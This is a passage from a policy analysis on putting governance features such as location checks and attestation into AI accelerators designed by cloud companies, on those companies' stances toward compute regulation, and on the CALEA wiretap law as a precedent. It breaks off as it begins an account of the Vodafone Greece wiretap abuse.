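None of the four companies designs its chips entirely alone. Broadcom helped to design the TPU 8t, Google's current training chip, and MediaTek reportedly leads on the related 8i, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. In August 2026 Google also agreed to design custom chips with Marvell. Hart (2026), in *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon*, says that Google gave Marvell a warrant for $12.2 billion of shares as part of the deal. Marvell probably gave the warrant to Google, since chip suppliers sometimes reward large customers for orders with the right to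 buy their shares. If so, the $12.2 billion is what Google would pay for Marvell shares, and is a poor guide to its spending on chips.

A design partner could develop a security circuit once and offer it to several cloud companies, which would make a governance feature cheaper. But the partner has no obvious reason to push for a feature that its customer hasn't requested.

### Chips that never change hands

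Smugglers usually get chips by having a shell company buy them, which they can't do with TPUs that Google keeps. An employee might steal a few chips, or some might disappear in transit or when Google scraps old machines, but diverting thousands from a guarded data centre would be very difficult without Google's help.

A stolen TPU has also been hard to use, because Google connects its chips in specially designed racks and wrote much of the software they need. This protection is weakening as Google tries to attract customers, because software that helps legitimate buyers move from Nvidia would also help a smuggler's customers. PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building AI models, now works directly with TPUs in two widely used programs for running models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Amazon has published a similar tool for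 Trainium.

Cloud companies also have their own reasons to know where their chips are. *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, 2025) cites two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations who said that Google already tracked its in-house AI chips, and others in its data centres, for security purposes. Google didn't respond to a request for comment. Reuters doesn't describe the method, which could be anything from an inventory database to signed replies from each chip. A database is enough for Google, which controls the staff and machines that update it, but an outside verifier would want evidence that Google couldn't edit.

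The argument about foreign buyers' trust hardly applies to rented chips. A bank in Frankfurt that rents TPUs already depends on Google to run them, and Google can cut it off without a kill switch in the hardware. A location check would give Google no new power over the bank. The bank might still worry that the US government could pressure an American cloud company, but it would have that worry with or without governance features in the chip.

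### Reasons to resist anyway

Mark Lohmeyer, a Google Cloud executive, says in IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026) that cloud customers need their data to stay private "even from the underlying infrastructure". Google offers them confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts and isolates a customer's data so that the cloud company's own staff can't read it. A rule that required Google to report what customers were computing would conflict directly with that privacy. Metering chip use would conflict with it less, though a record of when and for how long a customer used 20,000 chips could still reveal that it was training a large model. A location check reveals none of this, so confidentiality is a poor reason to object to one.

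The cloud companies also have secrets of their own. Suppose an inspector learned that Google had run 50,000 TPU 8t chips for 60 days. Each can do up to 12.6 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second. If the chips achieved 40% of that, the total would be

50,000 × 12.6 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.18 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

A rival could use that figure to estimate the size of Google's next model and perhaps when it would be ready. Nvidia would expose much less about itself by metering its customers' chips, because most of the training runs would belong to other companies. Google could limit the exposure by reporting only whether a run had exceeded a threshold, but the inspector would need a way to check that answer.

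Cloud companies would also earn no revenue to offset the cost of making their own chips verifiable. Nvidia can hope that a location check will help it obtain export licences, whereas Google would gain no sales by making the TPUs in its own buildings verifiable. The check itself would be cheap for a company that already tracks its chips, but hosting inspectors, keeping them away from customers' data and answering their questions would take staff time.

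A feature that could stop the chip would be more costly, because the cloud company would suffer the outage itself. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said in September 2026 that its AI servers pay for themselves in under two years, according to *Google* (2026), an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. A cluster that cost $1 billion would earn at least $1.4 million a day on average over that period. If a faulty licence server shut it down, Google would lose that money directly. When Nvidia sells the chips, its customer would usually bear most of such a loss, because sales contracts limit what the vendor owes.

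### Google and Amazon become vendors

Google's first deliveries of TPUs to customers' own data centres were small. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, disclosed them in July without naming the customers (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Google still kept most of its TPUs, and chief executive Sundar Pichai said its first priority was having enough for its own leading AI models.

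Larger deals followed. Tom's Hardware reported in October that Meta now runs AI models on TPUs in its own data centres. Oracle will be the first rival cloud company to offer them, starting in 2027, according to TechRadar's *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*. In November Google introduced a confidential version, the TPU 8tx, which selected customers will be able to install on their own premises.

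Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος quotes forecasts for TPU sales in 2027 ranging from $62.5 billion (TD Cowen) to $99 billion (Wells Fargo). Even the lower forecast is nearly twice AMD's current annual rate of data-centre revenue, but the higher one is only a little more than Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter of 2026.

Google is in a somewhat different position from Nvidia when it sells TPUs to Meta or Oracle. Smuggling is unlikely because both buyers are big American companies that guard their data centres and have reputations to protect. The risk would rise if Google sold TPUs to small cloud companies in South-East Asia. It would have to look for the red flags that BIS lists, and it could face the same questions about missing chips as Nvidia. Buyers might also worry about updates signed with Google's key, as they might with Nvidia's.

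On the other hand, selling chips gives Google a commercial reason to build better attestation. An AI company that runs its model on a TPU in someone else's building needs to know that the hardware is genuine and has not been tampered with. Lohmeyer argues that the 8tx reduces the risk of a data centre's operator accessing sensitive data, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Much of the same technology could support a location check.

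Amazon is about a year and a half behind. In July its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said there was a "real chance" of selling Trainium outside AWS. By October he had said Amazon intended to do so in late 2027, according to Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Amazon plans to start with complete racks, and its engineers are testing how the chips work with other companies' networking equipment. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act in December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to finish its rule at about the time the first racks ship. Amazon could plan for the rule while still designing the product, which is easier than changing chips that customers already have.

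If a compulsory feature put off foreign buyers, Amazon could keep the chips and rent them to the same customers through its own cloud, an option Nvidia mostly lacks. Jassy explained that TSMC can make only a limited number of chips, so Amazon has to decide how many to sell and how many to keep. A sale brings in money immediately, but a chip in Amazon's cloud works for five or six years and earns more overall. Amazon would therefore lose less than Nvidia from a mandate and have less reason to spend money fighting one.

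Microsoft has discussed supplying Maia chips to Anthropic but had not reached a final deal as of October. If Anthropic rented the chips through Microsoft's cloud, they would stay in Microsoft's data centers, and Microsoft's incentives would barely change.

### What Titan, Nitro and Caliptra can prove

Cloud companies that design their own accelerators already have security hardware that resembles parts of a governance system. They built it to protect themselves and their customers from hackers, dishonest staff and tampering during manufacture. It is therefore mostly designed to provide proof to the owner or the customer, and a regulator who suspected the owner would need further proof.

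Titan is a small security chip that Google installs in its servers. Before a server's main processor starts, Titan checks that the processor's firmware carries a valid signature. Each Titan also has its own cryptographic identity, which Google records when the chip is made, so a server can prove to Google's network which machine it is. In principle, a Titan could sign a random number sent by an outsider, which would prove that a particular Google server had answered. But Google runs the system that certifies these identities, so the outsider would have to trust Google about which servers were genuine. A Titan on a server's main board also doesn't by itself show how many TPUs the server has or what they are calculating.

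The TPU 8tx would come closer. According to TechRadar, AMD's processor in the host computer checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. That makes the individual accelerator identifiable. However, Google had not published key details of the system by mid-November, and Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* still listed it as "coming soon". Outside experts can't yet judge how hard it would be to fake a TPU's identity.

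Amazon's Nitro is a set of cards and chips that take over networking, storage and security from a server's main processor. A customer can use it to create an enclave, a sealed-off virtual machine that even the customer's own administrators can't log in to. Nitro then issues a signed statement identifying the program that started in the enclave. Customers use this statement to release a decryption key only to the program they expect.

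An outside verifier could use a signed statement from an Amazon enclave to confirm that Amazon was running an unmodified copy of an agreed monitoring program. The statement would not show whether the program was receiving accurate data, because an enclave runs on ordinary processors and cannot directly observe the Trainium chips. Amazon also signs the statement with its own keys, so a verifier who didn't trust Amazon would need an independent check on the hardware.

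Caliptra is the most useful of the three for an outsider. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched it in 2022 as an open-source design for a root of trust, the part of a chip whose correct behaviour all the other security checks depend on. Chip designers can build it into a processor or accelerator. In outline, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret value that software can't read.
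2. When the chip starts, permanent code calculates a hash of the first firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware.
3. Caliptra combines the secret with the hash to produce a signing key. Altered firmware therefore leads to a different key.
4. The chip uses this key for remote attestation, and the vendor's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

Caliptra's design is public, so a foreign government could study it for backdoors, which it can't do in the same way with Titan or Nitro. Several vendors could also use one format, so a verifier wouldn't need a different system for each company's chips. But reading the design doesn't prove that a finished chip matches it. The verifier would have to take apart a sample, and even then might miss a small change. The vendor also still issues the certificates. The four companies support Caliptra, but their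 current accelerators may not all contain it.

A signed reply from Caliptra doesn't include a location, but an outsider could estimate one by using a server it controlled to time the reply. Chips that never reply are a harder problem for a regulator interested in AI development. If Google proved the location of 100,000 TPUs, the proof wouldn't reveal another 50,000 in a building it hadn't mentioned.

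The design partners and TSMC could help here, because they have their own records of how many chips they made. A verifier could compare those records with the chips that responded and ask Google to account for the rest. Electricity use provides another check. At 167 kilowatts per rack, a site supplying 100 megawatts to its computers could run about 57,000 Maia 300 chips. If Microsoft had declared only 40,000, it would have to explain what was using the other 30 megawatts.

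### The gap in rules about sales and exports

Foster's 2025 plan, as Reuters described it, dealt with chips after their sale, while the Chip Security Act applies to exports and transfers abroad. Both approaches fit the problem of smuggling, but they leave out many of the accelerators that cloud companies design for themselves. What a rule leaves out depends on whether a sale or an export triggers it:

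| Accelerator | Rule for sold chips | Rule for exported chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU that a Malaysian neocloud buys | Covered | Covered |
| Nvidia GPU that Microsoft buys for Virginia | Covered | Not covered |
| TPU that Google sells to Meta for Ohio | Covered | Not covered |
| TPU that Google uses in Singapore | Not covered | Probably covered |
| TPU that Google uses in Iowa | Not covered | Not covered |

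An export rule probably covers the TPU in Singapore, because sending a controlled chip abroad can count as an export even if the owner stays the same. Under the June version of the Chip Security Act, though, Commerce could let Google satisfy the requirement with a signed statement.

Google and Amazon together account for 30% of shipments, and most of their chips stay in their own data centres. If the aim is to stop chips from reaching China, leaving out those in US data centres does little harm. Leaving them out matters much more if the aim is to check who is training very powerful AI models, since Google develops its own on TPUs and Anthropic has used more than a million Trainium chips. Extending an export rule to TPUs would not be enough for that second aim, because the rule would still miss chips used in the United States, including Nvidia's.

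A rule that covered only chips that are sold would also favour companies that make their own. The advantage would be trivial if the rule required a location check, but it could be significant if sold chips needed a licence for large training runs and in-house chips didn't. Big AI developers could avoid the licence by designing their own accelerators, which OpenAI and Anthropic are already working on for other reasons, according to iDNES.cz. Applying the rule to whoever operates the chips would remove that advantage, but Google would then have to satisfy an outside verifier about hardware it had never intended to sell.

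## Where cloud providers stand on rules for computing power

A rule for chip operators would fall mostly on cloud companies. These companies have already responded to several attempts to control who uses computing power, through customer checks, export limits and priority for American buyers. None of these measures required a governance feature in a chip, so the companies' responses are only indirect evidence of how they would react to one. The responses do show which burdens each company will accept or fight.

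### Identifying foreign customers

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to check the identity of their foreign customers and report any who use it to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rules would also apply to foreign resellers of American cloud services, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024).

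The big cloud companies objected to the Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule. *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, argued the rule would undermine its own security aims by driving customers to foreign providers or to less secure machines of their own. Microsoft wanted Commerce to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and ask for less information, according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). Microsoft and Google Cloud had also objected to an earlier version of the plan, which began under the first Trump administration. They argued that their existing measures against abuse already met the government's aims, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based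 approach’ to prevent abuse*.

Several trade associations made a more constructive proposal in a joint letter. According to SIIA, a software industry group that signed it, the associations preferred programmes to deter abuse over identity checks, which they worried would erode foreign customers' trust. They also wanted Commerce to consider the reports on AI training separately.

The companies had much the same interests on this proposal. They all sold to foreigners and would have paid for the checks, while their foreign competitors would not. AWS's prediction about lost customers is hard to assess because Commerce had not finished the rule when the Biden administration left office. Most business customers already give a cloud company their name and payment details, so a basic identity check seems unlikely to drive many away. A foreign government or bank might care more if its cloud provider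 reported to Washington what it was training.

A location check would avoid most of these objections, but metering would produce records close to what the training reports would have contained.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule. The rule sorted countries into three groups: the United States and 18 allies, which could import advanced chips freely; China and other adversaries, which could import none; and everyone else, known as Tier Two, which could import limited quantities. A large cloud company could apply to become a "universal validated end user", which would let it build data centres in many countries under one approval if it met security standards.

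The White House (2025) said the rule would streamline licensing, and for some companies it might have. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim of RAND explains that Microsoft had needed a separate export licence for every shipment to countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Under the new scheme, one approval would have covered all of these shipments, and Heim thought this would make things easier for the hyperscalers.

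Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* supported keeping the rule's requirements for secure, certified data centres and its strict duties on operators to prevent diversion. It also asked for more money for Commerce to enforce them. But Microsoft wanted to abolish the limits on quantity, which covered countries where it already had data centres or was building them. It had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland, a NATO member that the rule put in Tier Two. Microsoft said customers there were worried about whether they could buy enough computing power in future.

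This position suited Microsoft. It could afford the security standards, which smaller competitors would have found harder to meet, but the limits on quantity would have restricted its growth. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes the commercial effect bluntly in its subtitle, which includes the words "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears".

Oracle attacked almost the whole rule. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, its executive vice-president Ken Glueck (2024) called an early draft a worse idea than the Clipper chip. He mainly argued that a country denied American GPUs could compensate by using more of the weaker Chinese ones. That is partly right, but more chips also need more electricity and faster links between them, and Huawei had few chips to export.

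Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, also objected to the requirements for becoming a validated end user. Oracle would have had to bring commercial data centres up to FedRAMP High, a standard the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified data. The standard involves annual outside audits and controls on staff. He said that thousands of existing data centres did not meet it and had no reason to. The practical burden would be heavier for a company with many smaller sites than for one building a few very large ones.

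Some of Glueck's other claims were weaker. He wrote that the rule would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80%, without showing how he got the number. That figure is hard to reconcile with five American companies owning 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. He also called fears of diversion unfounded because supply chains were tightly controlled, but Huang has since conceded that smugglers took Nvidia chips into China. Glueck's narrower point, that nobody could secretly remove huge numbers of GPUs from an American cloud company, still seems right.

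Oracle's business with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was another reason for it to worry. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a research firm, told ChinaTalk that ByteDance was a top customer at Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He thought some of the capacity American companies were adding in Malaysia was probably for ByteDance. The rule didn't ban renting chips to Chinese companies remotely, but Malaysia was in Tier Two, and the limits there would have constrained the growth of that business. Glueck didn't mention ByteDance in either post, and Oracle would have had a reason to object anyway because of the security standards.

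Google took a position between the two. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), filed that March, supported the rule's security aims but said the rule imposed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It also called for BIS to have more resources and its own AI tools for monitoring supply chains and catching smugglers. Anthropic, which rents its computing power from cloud companies, instead asked for tighter limits on Tier Two, according to Fortune (2025).

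On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it was scrapping it in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The companies that opposed the rule got the outcome they wanted, though the new administration had its own reasons for reversing its predecessor's policy.

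The Diffusion rule is more closely connected to governance features than the public argument about it suggests. In October 2023 the government had asked industry for ideas about diversion and raised the possibility of on-chip controls. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, told ChinaTalk that the reaction was "pretty lukewarm". He said that without such controls, the government could find out where the chips were going only through a scheme like the Diffusion rule. If he is right, companies that were unenthusiastic about chip features later had to fight a licensing system that partly substituted for them. He didn't say which companies had responded, so this isn't evidence against any particular cloud provider.

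### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, short for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence, would have given American buyers of advanced chips priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern. Before exporting the chips to those countries, a company would have had to certify that it was meeting American demand. Nvidia and two of its biggest customers took opposite sides on the bill.

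The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, but the House version did not contain it, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Senate passes bill that forces AI chipmakers to prioritize sales*, so the two chambers had to negotiate. In early November a bipartisan group of senators also introduced it as a separate bill, Brookings reports, which gave supporters another route if the final defence bill left the measure out.

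In *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren presented it as help for small businesses and start-ups that had to wait behind China's technology giants. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that while chips were scarce, every chip sold abroad was one that Americans could not use.

Nvidia replied that its foreign sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything" and that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". It pointed out that the H20, its main product for China at the time, used different parts from the H100, H200 and Blackwell chips that Americans wanted. It also attributed the idea to "doomer science fiction", although the bill's sponsors had raised waiting times.

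Nvidia was right about the H20, because American buyers were not waiting for a deliberately weakened chip and the company was selling very few in China anyway. The argument is weaker for the more powerful chips Nvidia hoped to sell there, which could take memory and manufacturing capacity from American orders. But Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in China reached only $2.4 billion in their best reported quarter of 2026, about 2% of its revenue, so giving all of those chips to American buyers would barely have shortened their wait.

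The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had publicly supported the bill and that officials at Amazon Web Services had told Senate staff, only in private, that they did too, according to *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*, a Reuters story reprinted by Ammon News. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Amazon declined to comment, and Microsoft did not immediately respond. The evidence is weaker for Amazon than for Microsoft because it is a second-hand account of private conversations, although some headlines made Amazon's support sound like a public campaign.

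Both companies stood to benefit from the bill. They buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, and a legal right to buy first would have helped them whenever supply was short. They also compete abroad with Alibaba and other Chinese cloud companies, which would have had to wait longer for chips. The bill would have cost them almost nothing, because Nvidia would have had to do the certifying and lose the sales.

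Google and Meta had not taken a position. Google may have stayed silent because its TPUs make it less dependent on Nvidia, but it also rents out Nvidia GPUs and could have had other reasons.

The final defence bill in December 2025 left out the GAIN AI Act after Nvidia led a lobbying effort against it, with White House support. Trump had not taken a position when the Journal published its report, but David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, and other officials had already told Banks, the lead sponsor, that the bill would achieve little because Commerce already regulated chip exports. In December, Trump also approved sales of the H200 to China, the kind of sale that the act would have made conditional on meeting American demand first.

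Microsoft and Amazon probably lost to Nvidia, their supplier, because they didn't try as hard, even though each spends much more on political influence than most companies. The bill threatened Nvidia's freedom to choose its customers in a market that Huang valued at $50 billion a year, while it offered those customers only a slightly shorter wait. Amazon also had little reason to quarrel openly with a supplier whose chips it still needed. The House had never passed the measure, so Nvidia and the White House only had to keep it out of a compromise.

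### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could usually rent one in another country. BIS had told cloud companies that its export rules did not cover computing capacity provided as a service, since the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of 2026 China would get about 24% of its computing capacity from data centres abroad, three-quarters of it in South-East Asia (UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*).

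The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a company based in China or another restricted country access to a large amount of computing power. A data centre that already provides such access has 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they report every month.

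The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". One chip's score is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 chips. Renting out that many at $3 an hour each would bring in about $20 million a year. Small Chinese customers are therefore unaffected, but a neocloud that depends on one large Chinese customer could lose most of its business.

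The effect on a cloud company depends on where it has its headquarters as well as whom it serves:

| Data centre | New licence to receive chips? | Licence to rent above the threshold to a Chinese company? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in Malaysia | No, if Microsoft reports monthly | Yes |
| Malaysian neocloud in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| German neocloud in Germany | No | Yes |

American hyperscalers thus gain an advantage over local competitors in five growing markets, similar to the one validated status would have given them under the Diffusion rule. They also lose large Chinese customers, which would affect Oracle and Google most if Patel's description of their business in early 2025 is still accurate. An exemption for recommendation systems in online shops and social media might let ByteDance keep renting some capacity for TikTok, but not for training a large language model.

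The hyperscalers can't count on keeping this advantage. Trump has recently talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), though the law firm could not tell how his remarks might become policy. The hyperscalers might therefore prefer not to complain about a rule that treats them fairly well.

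Comments are due by 19 January 2027, so the cloud companies have yet to state their formal positions. They will probably focus on customer checks. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip supplier must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve this red flag before shipping anything. This brings back part of the 2024 proposal that Amazon and Microsoft opposed, but the pressure now comes through Nvidia and other suppliers.

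Foreign operators may struggle to comply. MBSB Research analyst Royce Tan says in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) that most Malaysian data centres have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some provide only the building, power and cooling, while another company owns the servers and rents them out, so they may not know who is using the chips. Malaysia's trade ministry did not have details of operators' Chinese customers when the rule took effect.

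According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now maintains that its rules have banned these rentals since 2023. Companies that relied on its old advice would then have been breaking the law for years, so cloud companies with Chinese customers have strong reason to contest this claim.

Governance features would help only a little with this rule. A GPU's location doesn't reveal who is renting it, although eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* presents Nvidia's compulsory monitoring software as a way to apply the rule. Knowing how many GPUs a site has would at least show whether the site could exceed the threshold. A site with 300 H100s could not, unless its owner linked it to others.

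### Finding allies for chip features

Microsoft accepted security standards it could meet, while Oracle rejected them. Both opposed limits on their own growth, but Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, which put the burden on Nvidia. Whether a company would support a governance feature therefore depends less on its general attitude to regulation than on who would have to run the feature and what it would replace.

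The public statements by Microsoft, Google and Oracle on the Diffusion rule, and Amazon's objection in 2024, don't show whether any of the four supports or opposes governance features in chips. Microsoft discussed the security of data centres and did not mention chip features. Oracle's Glueck compared export licences and quotas to the Clipper chip, but licences and quotas put nothing in the hardware. Google's comments on export controls did not mention chip features either. Elsewhere in the same filing, it suggested joint research with the government on "chip security", but it listed this alongside confidential computing, so it probably meant protection from hackers. Amazon's objection concerned information about customers.

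Their arguments do suggest what might persuade them. Microsoft wanted anti-diversion duties without limits on quantity, and a reliable location check would make those limits easier for regulators to drop. Glueck wanted regulation to focus on very large clusters, based on an understanding of what they were, who controlled them and who their customers were. Attestation could help show what hardware such a cluster contained, although a company's own records might be enough for American clouds. Google wanted BIS to get better at catching smugglers. A neocloud in Malaysia would find a location check most attractive if it made getting an export licence quicker or more certain.

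That coalition would probably break up if the rules required metering or expiring licences instead of location checks. Metering would revive the dispute over customers' data, and expiring licences could shut down the cloud companies' own clusters.

The hyperscalers have less to gain even from location checks than they did from the GAIN AI Act, which offered them chips. The 2026 versions of the Chip Security Act could let them comply by signing statements about their own data centres, so they could support the act without needing a hardware feature. The foreign neoclouds that would have to run such a feature have much less influence in Congress. Supporters of chip features may therefore find Nvidia a more useful ally than its largest customers, as long as the law accepts something close to the software Nvidia has already built.

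## CALEA: how the United States made telecoms build in wiretap access

Congress has already made one industry build government access into its products. The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) requires American telephone companies to run networks that police can tap with a court order. Customers did not want to pay for this, and equipment makers had little reason to offer it, so the law had to give the whole industry new incentives.

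Before 1994, telephone companies had to help with wiretaps but did not have to design their networks so that a wiretap would work. That mattered little while police could attach a wire to a suspect's line. Then the companies introduced mobile phones, call forwarding and digital switches (the computers that connect calls), and a call might never pass along the line the police were tapping. A company that paid to restore police access would have had higher costs than its rivals and gained no customers.

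### What the statute requires

Section 103 lists four things a telephone company, or carrier, must be able to do:

1. isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, without picking up anyone else's;
2. isolate the data showing whom the subscriber calls and who calls back, if it is reasonably available;
3. deliver both in a form that the government can send to a place away from the carrier's premises;
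4. do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's privacy and the secrecy of the investigation.

CALEA specifies the capabilities companies must provide and leaves the engineering to them. Police cannot use it to demand a particular design or to keep a new product off the market. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Apple relied partly on CALEA when it refused to unlock an iPhone for the FBI.

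Section 106 requires manufacturers to supply carriers with the necessary interception features "on a reasonably timely basis and at a reasonable charge". A carrier could not rewrite the software in another company's switch, just as a data centre cannot rewrite Nvidia's firmware. Without section 106, a carrier might have broken the law because its supplier wouldn't help. Allowing a charge also meant that manufacturers could sell these features as a product.

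Under Section 107's safe harbour, a company complies with the law if it follows a standard published by an industry body. A manufacturer could then build one version of its equipment for all its American customers and know it was legal. Anyone who thought the standard was deficient could ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to write a better one.

Under the U.S. Code, a court can fine a carrier or manufacturer up to $10,000 for each day it disobeys an order to comply. That is at most $3.65 million a year, a small sum for a big telephone company. Before issuing the order, the court must find that police have no reasonable alternative and that the company could comply, or could have if it had acted in time. The fine was therefore probably a minor reason to obey compared with the need to stay on good terms with a regulator that controls much else in the business.

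Congress also authorised $500 million to adapt equipment that carriers had installed by 1 January 1995. Any switch the government didn't pay to adapt counted as compliant until the carrier replaced it or significantly upgraded it. Carriers had to pay for newer equipment themselves and got no national surcharge on customers' bills to cover it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. But if the FCC agreed that compliance was not reasonably achievable, the government had to pay the extra cost or excuse the carrier.

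### Delays and costs

Carriers had four years to comply, until October 1998. The FBI had to specify what police needed, which took much of that time. GAO's *Status of CALEA Implementation* (1996) found that, 17 months after CALEA became law, the FBI had not finalised its requirements or paid any carrier.

The industry published its standard, J-STD-025, in December 1997. The FBI thought it was inadequate and asked for nine more functions, which became known as the "punch list". One would have shown police when someone joined or left a conference call. Another would have recorded digits that a caller dialled after the call connected, such as a second telephone number or a bank password. Privacy groups thought the standard already gave police too much information, partly because it revealed which mobile phone mast a caller was using.

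Both sides took their complaints to the FCC, as section 107 allowed. In 1999 the FCC required six of the nine functions. A year later a court threw out four of the six because the FCC had not properly justified them, but it upheld the requirement to reveal which cell tower a call used. The FCC reinstated the four in 2002, more than four years after the industry published its standard. It had separately moved the deadline for the basic functions to June 2000.

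The FBI paid for wiretap functions faster than carriers deployed them. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004) reports that by April 2004 the FBI had paid or committed about $450 million for manufacturers' help, but had no agreements with carriers to deploy the results at the places that mattered most to police. The FBI had bought licences for the manufacturers' software, but each carrier still had to put it into service and had little to gain from doing so.

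The next audit, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), gives the FBI's estimates of how many switches had working CALEA software after ten years:

| Type of switch | Share with the software activated |
|---|---|
| Landline | 10–20% |
| Mobile, installed by 1 January 1995 | About 50% |
| Mobile, installed later | About 90% |

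These figures probably understate how much police could intercept, because the FBI had started with the locations it cared about most. Still, mobile carriers' compliance was much higher for newer switches, which they had to upgrade at their own expense, than for older ones the government had offered to pay for. That suggests the requirement achieved more than the subsidy, though newer switches were probably also easier to upgrade, which may explain some of the difference.

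What counted as a "reasonable charge" was also open to dispute. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the FBI got its licences for substantially less than the manufacturers first proposed. Only a switch's manufacturer could easily supply its software, so it had reason to ask a high price at first. In 2006 and 2007 the FBI spent another $4.6 million, nearly all of it to pay two carriers to deploy the functions.

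### From telephones to the internet

CALEA excludes "information services", such as email and websites. But it allows the FCC to treat the provider of a new service as a telephone company if the service replaces a substantial part of local telephone service and covering the provider is in the public interest. In 2005 the FCC used that power to extend CALEA to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with ordinary phone numbers.

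Universities, which run large networks of their own, were among those that sued. The American Council on Education put their cost of complying at $7 billion. The D.C. Circuit (2006), a federal appeals court, upheld the extension two to one, which surprised some observers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *DC Circuit Affirms FCC CALEA Broadband Order* (2006). Harry Edwards, the dissenting judge, wrote that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute". Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, also thought the ruling contradicted Congress's intent, according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*. The universities got some relief when the court confirmed that private networks were exempt. Everyone else had until 14 May 2007 to comply, according to K&L Gates' *D.C. Circuit Upholds Extension of CALEA to VoIP and Broadband Providers* (2006).

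The FCC applied CALEA, a law about telephones, to most American internet connections without a new vote in Congress, and foreign buyers of accelerators could reasonably worry about a similar expansion. An agency would find that harder today, because the court in 2006 deferred to the FCC's reading of an ambiguous law, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. However, the 2026 versions of the Chip Security Act explicitly give the Commerce Department the power to require further features, so it would not need to rely on a broad interpretation of the law.

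### Vodafone Greece

The best-known abuse of built-in wiretap functions happened in Greece. From around the Athens Olympics in August 2004 until March 2005, intruders listened to roughly 100 mobile phones on Vodafone Greece's network, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers.

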